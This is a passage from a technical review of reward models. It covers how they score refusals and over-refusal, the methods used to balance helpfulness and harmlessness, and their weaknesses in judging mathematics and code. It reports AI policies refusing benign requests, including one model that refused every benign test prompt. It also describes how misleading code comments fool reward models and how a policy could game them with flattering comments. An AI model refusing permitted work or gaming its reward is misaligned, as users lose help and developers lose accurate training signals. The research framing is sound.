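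The explanation is tentative because it rests on one pair of models. GPT-4 supplied most of RMB's labels, so some of the fall could reflect disagreement with GPT-4 about which answer is less harmful. Still, the result shows that increasing a model's size can reduce one safety fault and worsen another. Averaging the two figures would have hidden most of the change.

### How training data causes the lean

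The Bradley-Terry loss turns any imbalance in the training data into a difference in scores. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, and annotators chose the refusal in 900 of them. A reward model that ignored the prompts would minimise its loss by scoring every refusal 2.2 points above the compliant answer, because log(900/100) is about 2.2. If annotators had chosen the refusal in only 50 pairs, the model would score refusals 2.9 points below compliant answers.

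A real reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn when a refusal is the right answer if its training pairs are varied enough. If nearly all the refusals in the data answer dangerous requests, few examples teach the model to give unnecessary refusals a lower score. Safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, like those in XSTest, supply the missing examples.

If the training data contains no refusals, the reward model doesn't learn directly how to score them, so their scores depend on the qualities it learned to reward in other answers. Annotators often prefer detailed and complete answers, and a short refusal is neither. The model is therefore likely to favour compliance, even though no pair in the data rewards a harmful answer.

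Lambert and colleagues say that the chat models Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used to train both. The alpha version scored higher than beta on Safety (74.3% compared with 61.0%) but lower on Chat (91.6% compared with 95.3%).

The paper links alpha's higher Safety score to the removal of refusals from "the dataset", but it is unclear which version's dataset this means. Removing refusals from alpha's data should have lowered its score, so the results make more sense if beta was trained without them. If so, removing them lowered the Safety score by about 13 points and may have improved results on ordinary conversation. The published score uses the swapped weights, which exaggerate any loss on prompts that a model should refuse.

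Preference data is not the only cause. The RewardBench paper compares Zephyr with three other models of similar size whose final training stage was also DPO on UltraFeedback.

| Model | Safety |
|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 74.3 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 73.3 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 62.3 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 61.0 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 52.9 |

These models started from different base models and had different instruction training before DPO. Tulu 2 scored 20 points higher than the Gemma version, so what a model learns before it sees preference pairs can matter at least as much as filtering those pairs. The Gemma version leaned strongly towards compliance. It ranked responses correctly for 92.4% of the safe XSTest prompts but only 25% of the dangerous requests.

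Scalar reward models show the same two influences. Malik and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model on either the Tulu or the Skywork preference data, with the same learning rate and one pass through each dataset. The model scored 78.7% on Safety with the Tulu data and 91.1% with the Skywork data. This 12.4-point gap is larger than any effect of model size in RewardBench 2, and the Skywork dataset is less than a third the size of the Tulu dataset.

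The starting model had a smaller effect. With both datasets combined, the reward model built on the SFT version of Tulu 3 scored 89.8%, compared with 86.0% for the one built on the version after DPO and 86.4% for the one built on the version after reinforcement learning. The team notes that the chat models themselves also became less safe after SFT, which suggests that how a reward model judges refusals depends partly on how its starting model handles them. However, each figure comes from the best of several runs, and chance could produce gaps almost as large as these.

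### Which kinds of refusal do they prefer?

So far, each comparison has treated refusing as a single behaviour, but an assistant can decline in many ways. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five responses to requests that might or might not be harmful:

- **Direct refusal** declines in a sentence, as in "I can't answer that."
- **Explained refusal** declines and gives a reason.
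- **Redirection** declines and offers related, safer information.
- **Partial compliance** gives general information without usable details, and never says that it is holding anything back.
- **Full compliance** answers the question in full.

The team first tested these on people. It wrote neutral questions and attached either a benign or a malicious motive to each. For example, a request for classic jokes might come from someone compiling a light-hearted book, or from someone who wants to rework the jokes to offend people. GPT-4o wrote the five responses to each question. Each of the 480 participants took part in eight exchanges, four as the benign user and four as the malicious user, and rated every response on seven-point scales.

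Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their assigned motive. Of the other four responses, partial compliance did best. It lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explained refusals and redirection fell in between. All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers could not check how seriously they took their roles.

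Zheng and colleagues then scored the same five kinds of response with five scalar reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. They used 45 of their own questions and 440 from CASE-Bench, a collection of requests that look harmful but can be harmless in the right context. Each model scored the responses with no motive given, with a benign motive and with a malicious motive.

On the neutral questions, most of the reward models favoured full and partial compliance when the motive was benign, and direct or explained refusals when it was malicious. The question stayed the same, so they were responding to more than alarming words in it.

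The reward models' preferences among refusals were often the reverse of the participants'. Partial compliance often ranked lowest of the four kinds of refusal, and several models scored direct refusals highest when the user's motive was malicious. The researchers suggest that these rewards help explain why the nine chat models they tested rarely used partial compliance.

The reward models may still be right to score partial compliance low. The study defines it as deliberately vague or incomplete, so a reward model trained to reward complete answers should score it low. So should one trained to reward honesty, because the response appears cooperative while hiding that it is a refusal. The participants' ratings can't settle whether the reward models are wrong, since participants favoured full compliance even when playing someone with bad intentions. A response that gave the same general information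 and openly said what it was leaving out might satisfy both standards, but none of the five categories quite matches it.

The reward models also differed in whether they favoured refusal at all. On the CASE-Bench requests, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a 13-billion-parameter Tulu model ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. Yet QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.8% on the Safety domain of RewardBench 2, where the compliant answers are always wrong.

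The quality of the compliant answers may explain the difference. Many of the compliant answers in RewardBench 2 came from models with weak safeguards or models instructed to misbehave. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the compliant answers, and the definition of full compliance requires an answer to maintain ethical standards. QRM-Gemma-2-27B may penalise harmful content without particularly favouring refusals. If so, it would do well on RewardBench 2 and still favour a careful answer over a refusal when a request merely looks dangerous.

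## How is helpfulness weighed against harmlessness in the reward?

Whether a reward model favours refusals depends largely on its training data, so developers have to decide how much weight to give harmlessness relative to helpfulness. They can train one reward model on comparisons of both qualities, so that a single score covers both, or score each quality separately and combine the scores with a formula. Early versions of both approaches often improved safety but led to needless refusals. Later designs have improved both safety and helpfulness, mostly by targeting penalties more precisely.

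### One reward model, two standards

Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. For one, crowdworkers asked an assistant for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which became the rejected reply. The team then trained reward models on mixtures of the two sets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons.

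Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did far worse than guessing on the other kind. If a user wants help planning a bank robbery, a more thorough plan is more helpful but also more harmful, so a model that has learned one standard well will get many of the other's labels backwards. Models trained on a mixture did well on both, and the team suggests that they learn to classify the request and then apply the matching standard.

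Larger models coped better with the conflict. Their accuracy depended less on the proportions of the mixture, and also less on the weight λ in a combined loss:

loss = loss on helpfulness pairs + λ × loss on harmlessness pairs

Raising λ, the weight on harmlessness, from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness seems specific to those two goals. Large reward models trained on both dialogue comparisons and summary comparisons did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone.

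Good accuracy on both helpfulness and harmlessness did not guarantee a good policy. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think these policies had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, because harmlessness is easier to learn. Replying "I can't answer that" gets a high harmlessness score on almost any attempt to provoke harm, while a high helpfulness score requires a different good answer to each request.

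The data made this worse because crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful reply. Conversations deteriorated as they went on, so the reward model rarely saw a thoughtful reply to a harmful request after the first turn. The team had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, but the comparisons taught the model what to avoid and very little about what to do instead. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

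### Why a single weight is hard to choose

Suppose a developer scores the two qualities separately and adds them up:

reward = helpfulness + w × harmlessness

The table gives invented scores for a benign prompt that sounds slightly dangerous and for a harmful one.

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Answer | 2 | −1 | 2 − w |
| Benign | Refusal | −1 | 1 | −1 + w |
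| Harmful | Answer | 2 | −3 | 2 − 3w |
| Harmful | Refusal | −1 | 1 | −1 + w |

On the benign prompt, the refusal scores higher than the answer when −1 + w > 2 − w, or w > 1.5. On the harmful prompt, it scores higher when −1 + w > 2 − 3w, or w > 0.75. The reward therefore favors answering the benign prompt and refusing the harmful one only when w is between 0.75 and 1.5. A policy trained with w = 0.5 would learn to answer both, and one trained with w = 2 would learn to refuse both.

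This range narrows if the reward model misjudges harm. If the harmlessness scores of the two answers were −1.5 and −2.5 instead of −1 and −3, the weight would have to lie between about 0.86 and 1.2. If the reward model couldn't distinguish killing a Python process from killing a person and scored both answers −2, the refusal would win on both prompts above w = 1 and lose on both below it, so no weight would work.

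Even when the harm scores are accurate, there may be no weight that works for both prompts. Suppose the harmful answer is detailed enough to score 5 for helpfulness. The refusal then scores higher only if w exceeds 1.5, but above 1.5 the refusal also scores higher on the benign prompt. Because the reward is a plain sum, a sufficiently helpful answer can outweigh any fixed penalty for harm.

### Two reward models and a switch

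Meta avoided the sum. *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the chat models of that name, describes one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, on the grounds that a single model might struggle to do well at both. A rule then chooses which score to use:

- If the prompt carries a tag for requests that might elicit unsafe answers, or if the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
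- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

The safety score runs from 0 to 1. Meta put the chosen score on a common scale and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy.

With this rule, a harmful answer to a tagged prompt earns no extra reward for being detailed. But helpfulness is also ignored when a benign prompt carries the tag, so a curt refusal can beat a useful answer that the safety model scores as slightly risky. On untagged prompts, the 0.15 threshold misses many unsafe answers. In Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers.

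The accuracy figures give mixed support for having two models. On pairs where annotators saw a significant difference, the safety model ranked 94.3% of the safety pairs correctly but only 64.6% of the helpfulness pairs. The helpfulness model ranked 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs correctly and 89.9% of the safety pairs, only 4.4 percentage points below the safety model. It had also trained on some safety comparisons, so it was already a mixed model to some extent.

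To measure the effect on the policy, Meta held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and raised the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000. Average safety scores rose markedly and average helpfulness scores stayed the same, although Meta's own reward models produced both sets of scores. In a separate measurement, testers trying to break the 7-billion-parameter version found 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour at first and 0.45 after several rounds of testing and retraining. Those rounds changed much more than the reward, so the drop is weak evidence about the switching rule itself.

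The measured rate of over-refusal depends on the prompts. When trained on all the safety data, Meta's model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet, and it rose on both sets as Meta added safety data. This is consistent with Röttger and colleagues' finding that a large Llama 2 chat model refused many safe prompts. An average helpfulness score can hide the problem because few ordinary prompts sound dangerous.

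### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats harmlessness as a constraint rather than a quantity to maximise. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, C, whose output is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

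The policy should then earn the highest average reward that keeps the average cost within a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the problem compactly as

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ d

where d is the limit. The standard way to solve such a problem is to maximise the average of R − λ(C − d), where λ is a penalty weight that changes during training. When the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. When the policy is safely within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness matters more.

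The multiplier λ plays the same role as w in the invented example, but training sets its value automatically. To test whether this automatic adjustment matters, Dai and colleagues also trained policies with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4's comparisons.

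Three rounds of training reduced the share of harmful answers that Alpaca-7B, a chat model, gave on the team's test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also preferred the final model, which gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Elo is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, and on its usual scale those gains mean winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model.

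The helpfulness gain is only indirect evidence about over-refusal. Many of the test prompts came from the harm categories or from deliberate attacks, and preferences between answers don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Labelling helpfulness and safety separately may have helped Safe RLHF as much as the constraint did. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. Training with conventional RLHF on those overall preferences made the model clearly more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

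The method has two weaknesses that better tuning wouldn't remove. First, the limit applies to the average across answers, so very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones. The team originally wanted every answer to satisfy the limit but found this hard to enforce. Second, the multiplier λ is the same for all prompts at any moment. When no single weight works, as with the unusually detailed harmful answer, λ can only settle at whatever value satisfies the limit.

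### Written rules

OpenAI's rule-based rewards replace general judgements of harm with a list of simple checks. In the system that Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe, a written policy assigns each kind of request one of three ideal responses: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal (for example, when a user mentions self-harm), or a full answer. A language model then estimates the probability that statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental" are true. The total reward is

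R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is one of the estimated probabilities or a combination of them, and each w is a weight.

A small optimisation sets the weights. The team generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a harmful answer, and used the rules to rank them. For every pair in which response a should beat response b, the loss is

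loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

If the better response scores 1.4 and the worse one 0.9, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so a laptop can fit them in a few minutes. Because the fit takes R_helpful into account, it can raise the penalty where the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer an especially high score. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand instead, the policies generally refused more benign prompts.

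The comparison covers three large policies. The first two columns of results come from human evaluators and the last two from automatic checks. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | No disallowed content | Benign prompts answered | No disallowed content, unsafe WildChat prompts | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 69.3 | 99.5 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
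| With written rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 99.5 |

The rules provided most of the safety that human labels did, with almost none of the extra refusals. The method required only 518 hand-labelled responses, which the team used to refine the wording of the checks. The automatic evaluation uses the same kind of checks as the training, so it could overstate how well the rules work. However, two separate moderation tools ranked the three policies in the same order on the WildChat prompts.

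The paper's main measure is less convincing. It is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two human-rated percentages, and comes to 97.1 for the policy trained with rules, 91.7 for the one trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for the one trained only for helpfulness. The helpfulness-only policy scores higher than the one trained on human safety labels, even though it produced disallowed content for about 31% of the unsafe WildChat prompts.

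Rules can also correct a reward model that is already too cautious. Adding them to the reward model trained on human safety labels cut over-refusal by about 16 points in a medium-sized policy. But the method depends on knowing which type of response each prompt calls for. An automatic labeller decided this during training, and people agreed with it on 85% of the prompts it marked for a full answer and 90% of those it marked for a brief refusal. The method also needs a capable model to check responses against the rules. Average accuracy on these checks rose from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest.

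### Grading the answer instead of the request

All of these systems treat some prompts as ones to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a model refuses can depend on how a request is worded. OpenAI's o3 model received two versions of a question, both asking for the same electrical settings for igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. It gave full instructions when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious.

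OpenAI's newer method, which it used for GPT-5, grades the final answer. One grader gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 0 is a serious violation of the content policy and values in between are for minor or borderline ones. Another gives it a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The reward is their product:

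r = h × s

Multiplying the scores means no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation. Suppose a full answer to a harmful request has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with good alternatives has h = 0.5 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so training favors useful refusals over bare ones. Llama 2's rule does not directly reward making refusals more useful.

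The safety grader's mistakes still matter. If it gives a perfect answer to a benign question a score of 0.7, the answer's reward is 0.7, which is higher than the reward for a refusal that offers alternatives. If it gives the answer 0.4, the refusal gets the higher reward. The reward can also favour a mild violation, because a fully helpful answer that deserves a safety score of 0.6 still beats the refusal.

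Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and graded the answers automatically. In the controlled experiment, the method made answers safer on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

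People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also rated the answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Share rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled: safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The failures were also milder. On prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could cause moderate or severe harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled experiment on these prompts, safety was the same with both methods and helpfulness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale.

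The evidence on over-refusal is weaker. The automatic helpfulness scores rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on benign ones, where needless refusals would show up. Part of the large gain comes from the scoring scale, which, much like the training reward, gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety guidance 2. The human ratings don't use that scale, so they are better evidence that the answers became more useful.

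The method also requires more of a reward model than earlier designs did. Zheng and colleagues found that several existing reward models rated partial compliance below outright refusal, so a developer couldn't simply use one of them to produce h.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Recent models reason in writing before they answer, so developers can also apply a reward to the reasoning. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (June 2026), Kim and Kumar argue that safety reasoning in open models is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. The models they tested rarely considered a harmful reading of a request, and when they did, the final answer tended to become less safe. Kim and Kumar think a model needs to examine such readings to tell an ambiguous request from a harmful one.

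The method therefore uses two opposing rewards on harmful prompts. One applies only to the reasoning and encourages the model to explore unsafe possibilities, up to a cap, while the other applies only to the answer and rewards safety. On harmless prompts, the whole response receives a helpfulness score, which is the average of scores from a Skywork reward model and a language model acting as a judge.

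The researchers had to keep the rewards separate. When they added the rewards together and applied the total to the whole response, the reasoning kept getting more harmful after the answers were safe, and answers to ordinary requests became less helpful. With separate rewards, the reasoning became more exploratory without this side effect.

They measured safety under two kinds of automated attack, and compliance with three sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They then combined safety and compliance into one score with a maximum of 1.

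| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Separate competing rewards, 1.5B | 0.930 |
| Competing rewards added together, 1.5B | 0.910 |
| TARS, an earlier reasoning-based method, 7B | 0.909 |
| Reward for a safe answer only, 1.5B | 0.892 |

The comparison among the 1.5-billion-parameter models is fair because they share a starting model and training data, and each model's results are averaged over four training runs. But the combined score is a poor measure of balance. It is a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the two squared rates), so it favours lopsided results. A model that refused everything could score 0.71, while its harmonic mean would be zero. A lead of 0.02 could come from a gain in one rate that outweighs a loss in the other.

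Kim and Kumar note that exploring the most harmful path may not be the best way to explore. A developer who shows the reasoning to users, or monitors it for signs of bad intent, would also have to deal with harmful text that the training deliberately encouraged.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Some researchers think helpfulness and harmlessness inherently conflict. The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data or both. The models trained only on harmlessness scored the answer above the refusal for 5.8% of the safe XSTest prompts. The models trained on both datasets often did worse than the better of the two kinds trained on one.

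The researchers also found that nearly half of the neurons most active on helpfulness data were among the most active on harmlessness data. Replacing the activity of these shared neurons in a mixed model shifted its judgements one way when the new activity came from a helpful specialist and the opposite way when it came from a harmless specialist. The researchers conclude that the two goals compete for the same neurons.

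The interference looks real, but its size is uncertain. Tanwar and Atanasova took the items that at least one specialist got right and calculated how many the mixed model also got right. The averages were 57% for helpfulness tasks and 62% for harmlessness tasks. Chance could account for much of the shortfall, because small models are often close to guessing on these benchmarks.

Some of the mixed models' apparent loss may not have been a loss of ability. The harmlessness specialists ranked 74% of one adversarial set correctly, compared with 23% for the helpfulness specialists, and the researchers attribute this to greater robustness. But the harmlessness specialists ranked only 18% correctly on an easy set where the better answer is obvious. A general tendency to give polished, helpful-looking answers low scores would explain both results.

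*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a trade-off between safety and helpfulness in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Across many DPO training runs, changes in the two fell close to a downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77), even when models were trained on both goals at once. The paper leaves open whether the cause is DPO, too little data or something fundamental.

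By contrast, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that the limits of Anthropic's dataset create much of the trade-off, which other researchers have mistaken for inevitable. They read about 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had marked as less harmful. The assistant declined for safety reasons or explained the harm in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5% it was harmless because it had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense, and in 43.7% it was still harmful, but less so than the alternative.

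These figures mean that the data gives a reward model few examples of a good refusal and many in which a useless reply wins. The labels may still be correct, since one bad reply can be better than another. Tanwar and Atanasova used the same dataset and small models, which Bai and colleagues found most sensitive to the conflict. Their results may therefore show the trade-off at close to its worst.

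A gap in the training data can strongly affect how often a policy refuses. At OpenAI, the first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety labels refused every benign prompt in their test. Only a third of the benign prompts in the training data included a refusal with a low rating, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The team replaced one of the weaker responses to each benign prompt with a refusal, and the next model no longer refused every benign prompt.

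Over-refusal may also happen because the model poorly distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked refusals during ordinary safety training and found that they rose together for both kinds of prompt. The model's internal representations of the two kinds were very similar, so learning to refuse one spread to the other. The paper proposes an extra stage before safety training that pushes these representations apart, which reduced over-refusal while largely preserving safety. That stage used XSTest's safe prompts, so the results on the other four over-refusal benchmarks are more meaningful. In the invented example, this kind of training moves the two harm scores apart and widens the range of weights that work.

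The evidence suggests that much of the measured trade-off is avoidable. In a controlled comparison, safe-completions made answers both safer and more helpful than refusal training did, so refusal training had not reached the best achievable balance. But some conflict would remain even with perfect labels and a perfect reward. A licensed technician and an arsonist could send the fireworks question in identical words, and any answer detailed enough for the technician would also help the arsonist. GPT-5 withheld the figures when OpenAI gave it this question, and suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data instead.

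## How well do reward models judge mathematics and code?

The best reward models rank more than 95% of RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs correctly. That figure overstates how well they judge reasoning, because in every mathematics pair the correct answer can be identified from its format alone. On harder tests, leading scalar models score roughly 70% to 80%. Larger models usually do better, but starting from a model that is good at mathematics can help as much as a tenfold increase in size.

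### Buggy programs and wrong solutions

The coding half of RewardBench's Reasoning section has 164 pairs in each of six languages: C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Each pair contains a correct program and one with a bug. If a function must pick the whole numbers out of a list, for example, the correct program returns the filtered list, while the buggy one builds the filtered list but returns the original. Each pair in the mathematics half contains a person's reference solution and a language model's wrong one.

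Lambert and colleagues recorded accuracies as low as 35% on mathematics and code. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 97.3%, while Llama 3 70B Instruct, acting as a judge, scored 78.5%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a model that scores 35% must be favoring something that the wrong answers have more of. In the mathematics pairs, that could be detail, because human-written reference solutions often skip steps.

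### A box around the right answer

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found a much simpler cue. In every mathematics pair, the correct solution uses a standard typesetting command to box its final answer, while the wrong solution gives its answer under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could score 100% on these pairs by always preferring the boxed answer.

To find out how much this mattered, the team swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. They tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, all from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, and average accuracy fell from about 89% to 79%. For a model that relied on the box, the swap removes a helpful cue and also adds a misleading one, so its accuracy with neutral formatting would probably lie between the two figures.

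The team also altered the Python pairs without changing what the programs do. In one test they added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the buggy one. In another they pasted the buggy program after the correct one, and the correct one after the buggy one. Every program ends by returning a result, so the pasted code never runs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of seven models ranked correctly. The last three are generative models.

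| Reward model | Maths, original | Maths, formats swapped | Python, original | Misleading comments | Other program pasted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 93 | 80 | 96 | 10 | 47 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95 | 73 | 93 | 22 | 15 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 94 | 95 | 96 | 56 | 39 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 91 | 71 | 80 | 39 | 49 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 95 | 80 | 97 | 21 | 62 |
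| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 97 | 83 | 99 | 42 | 49 |
| Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 84 | 79 | 98 | 63 | 81 |

With the misleading comments, eight of the ten models chose the buggy program more often than the correct one. When both programs carried the comment "# bad", most models did nearly as well as before, so the added text alone doesn't explain the errors. Larger models were not much more robust. The two Skywork-Critic models lost about the same amount of accuracy when the mathematics formats changed, and the larger one did better with misleading comments but worse with pasted code.

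Few programmers would write such comments, and milder changes had smaller effects. Nine of the ten models lost fewer than 10 points when variable names were shortened and extra spaces removed. The harsher tests still matter for training. A policy that happened to add flattering comments would get higher scores without writing better code, and reinforcement learning would then make it add them more often.

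Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this sensitivity by training a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. If s is the human rating of answer y, and y′ is a paraphrase of y, the loss is

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where α sets the strength of the second term. Without this term, the altered inputs lowered accuracy on the Reasoning section by 20.7 points, from 86.6% to 65.9%. With it, the drop was 15.8 points, from 84.9% to 69.1%. That is a modest improvement, but the training data consisted of open-ended conversations, so it is notable that judgements of mathematics and code improved at all.

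### One right solution among ten

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that the right solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs also have consistently fewer steps than the wrong ones, so a reward model could use the number of steps, as well as the format, to tell them apart. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) designed a test called RewardMATH to remove both cues. It has 483 problems, each with one right solution and nine wrong ones. The right solutions are human reference solutions that GPT-4 rewrote to resemble the wrong ones, which come from a range of language models. A reward model gets a problem right only if it scores the right solution above all nine wrong ones, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 10%.

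The table comes from *AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of models that solve mathematics problems and reward models that judge the solutions.

| Model | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 72.5 | 26.0 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 98.7 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 22.2 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 95.1 | 34.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 | 37.3 |
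| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (7B) | 78.5 | 51.3 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 68.5 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1 | 68.9 |

Having nine wrong solutions instead of one explains only part of these falls. The Skywork model ranked about 3.1% of the RewardBench pairs wrongly. If each wrong solution in RewardMATH also had a 3.1% chance of beating the right one, at least one of the nine would do so on at most 28% of the problems (9 × 3.1%), and the model would score at least 72%. It scored 22%. Most of the fall must come from wrong solutions that are harder to tell from right ones, as one would expect if the model had been relying on format and length.

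GPT-4o's results support the same conclusion. It scored 26 points below ArmoRM on RewardBench's mathematics pairs but more than five points above it on RewardMATH. GPT-4o is surely better at mathematics than ArmoRM, and only the RewardMATH result is consistent with that.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter model near the top on RewardBench scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that had come last on RewardBench. Most of the language models tested as judges scored close to zero on RewardMATH. In many of these failures, the judge rated the solutions one at a time and gave all ten the same rating. The judges might have shown more ability if they had been made to choose between solutions.

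The reward models that did best on RewardMATH were specialised for mathematics. To train theirs, the *AceMath* team collected solutions from 14 language models to about 350,000 problems, and used a program to mark each solution right or wrong by its final answer. This gave the reward models many examples of right and wrong solutions in the same style. They also had the advantage of training on problems similar to RewardMATH's, because the team used training problems from MATH, the collection from which RewardMATH's problems were taken.

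### Scores on other hard tests

ArmoRM scored 97.3% on the Reasoning section, but 60.6% on PPE Correctness and 66.1% on the four-way items in RewardBench 2's Math domain. On PPE Correctness, Liu and colleagues recorded 67.1% for GPT-4o and 69.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both used as judges, and 75.1% for their own 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3.

RM-Bench reports mathematics and code separately. The table shows the results in *CodeScaler*, whose reward model learned from programming problems alone.

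| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 65.3 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 89.9 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 70.5 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 88.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 73.6 | 80.6 | 96.5 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 79.9 | 76.9 | 83.0 | 96.4 |

For the two strongest models, code is the hardest of the four domains. CodeScaler beat the Skywork model by more on mathematics than on code, although its preference data contained no mathematics. The researchers think learning to judge code improves judgement in general. CodeScaler's ability to judge safety can't have come from the programming data, so it must have come from the starting model, and some of its ability to judge mathematics may have come from there too.

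Style still affects the best models. Across all four domains of RM-Bench, CodeScaler-8B scored 92.5% on the easy comparisons, 87.9% when the two answers matched in style, and 71.8% when the wrong answer had the more impressive style. The older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored far lower on this last group, at 42.1%.

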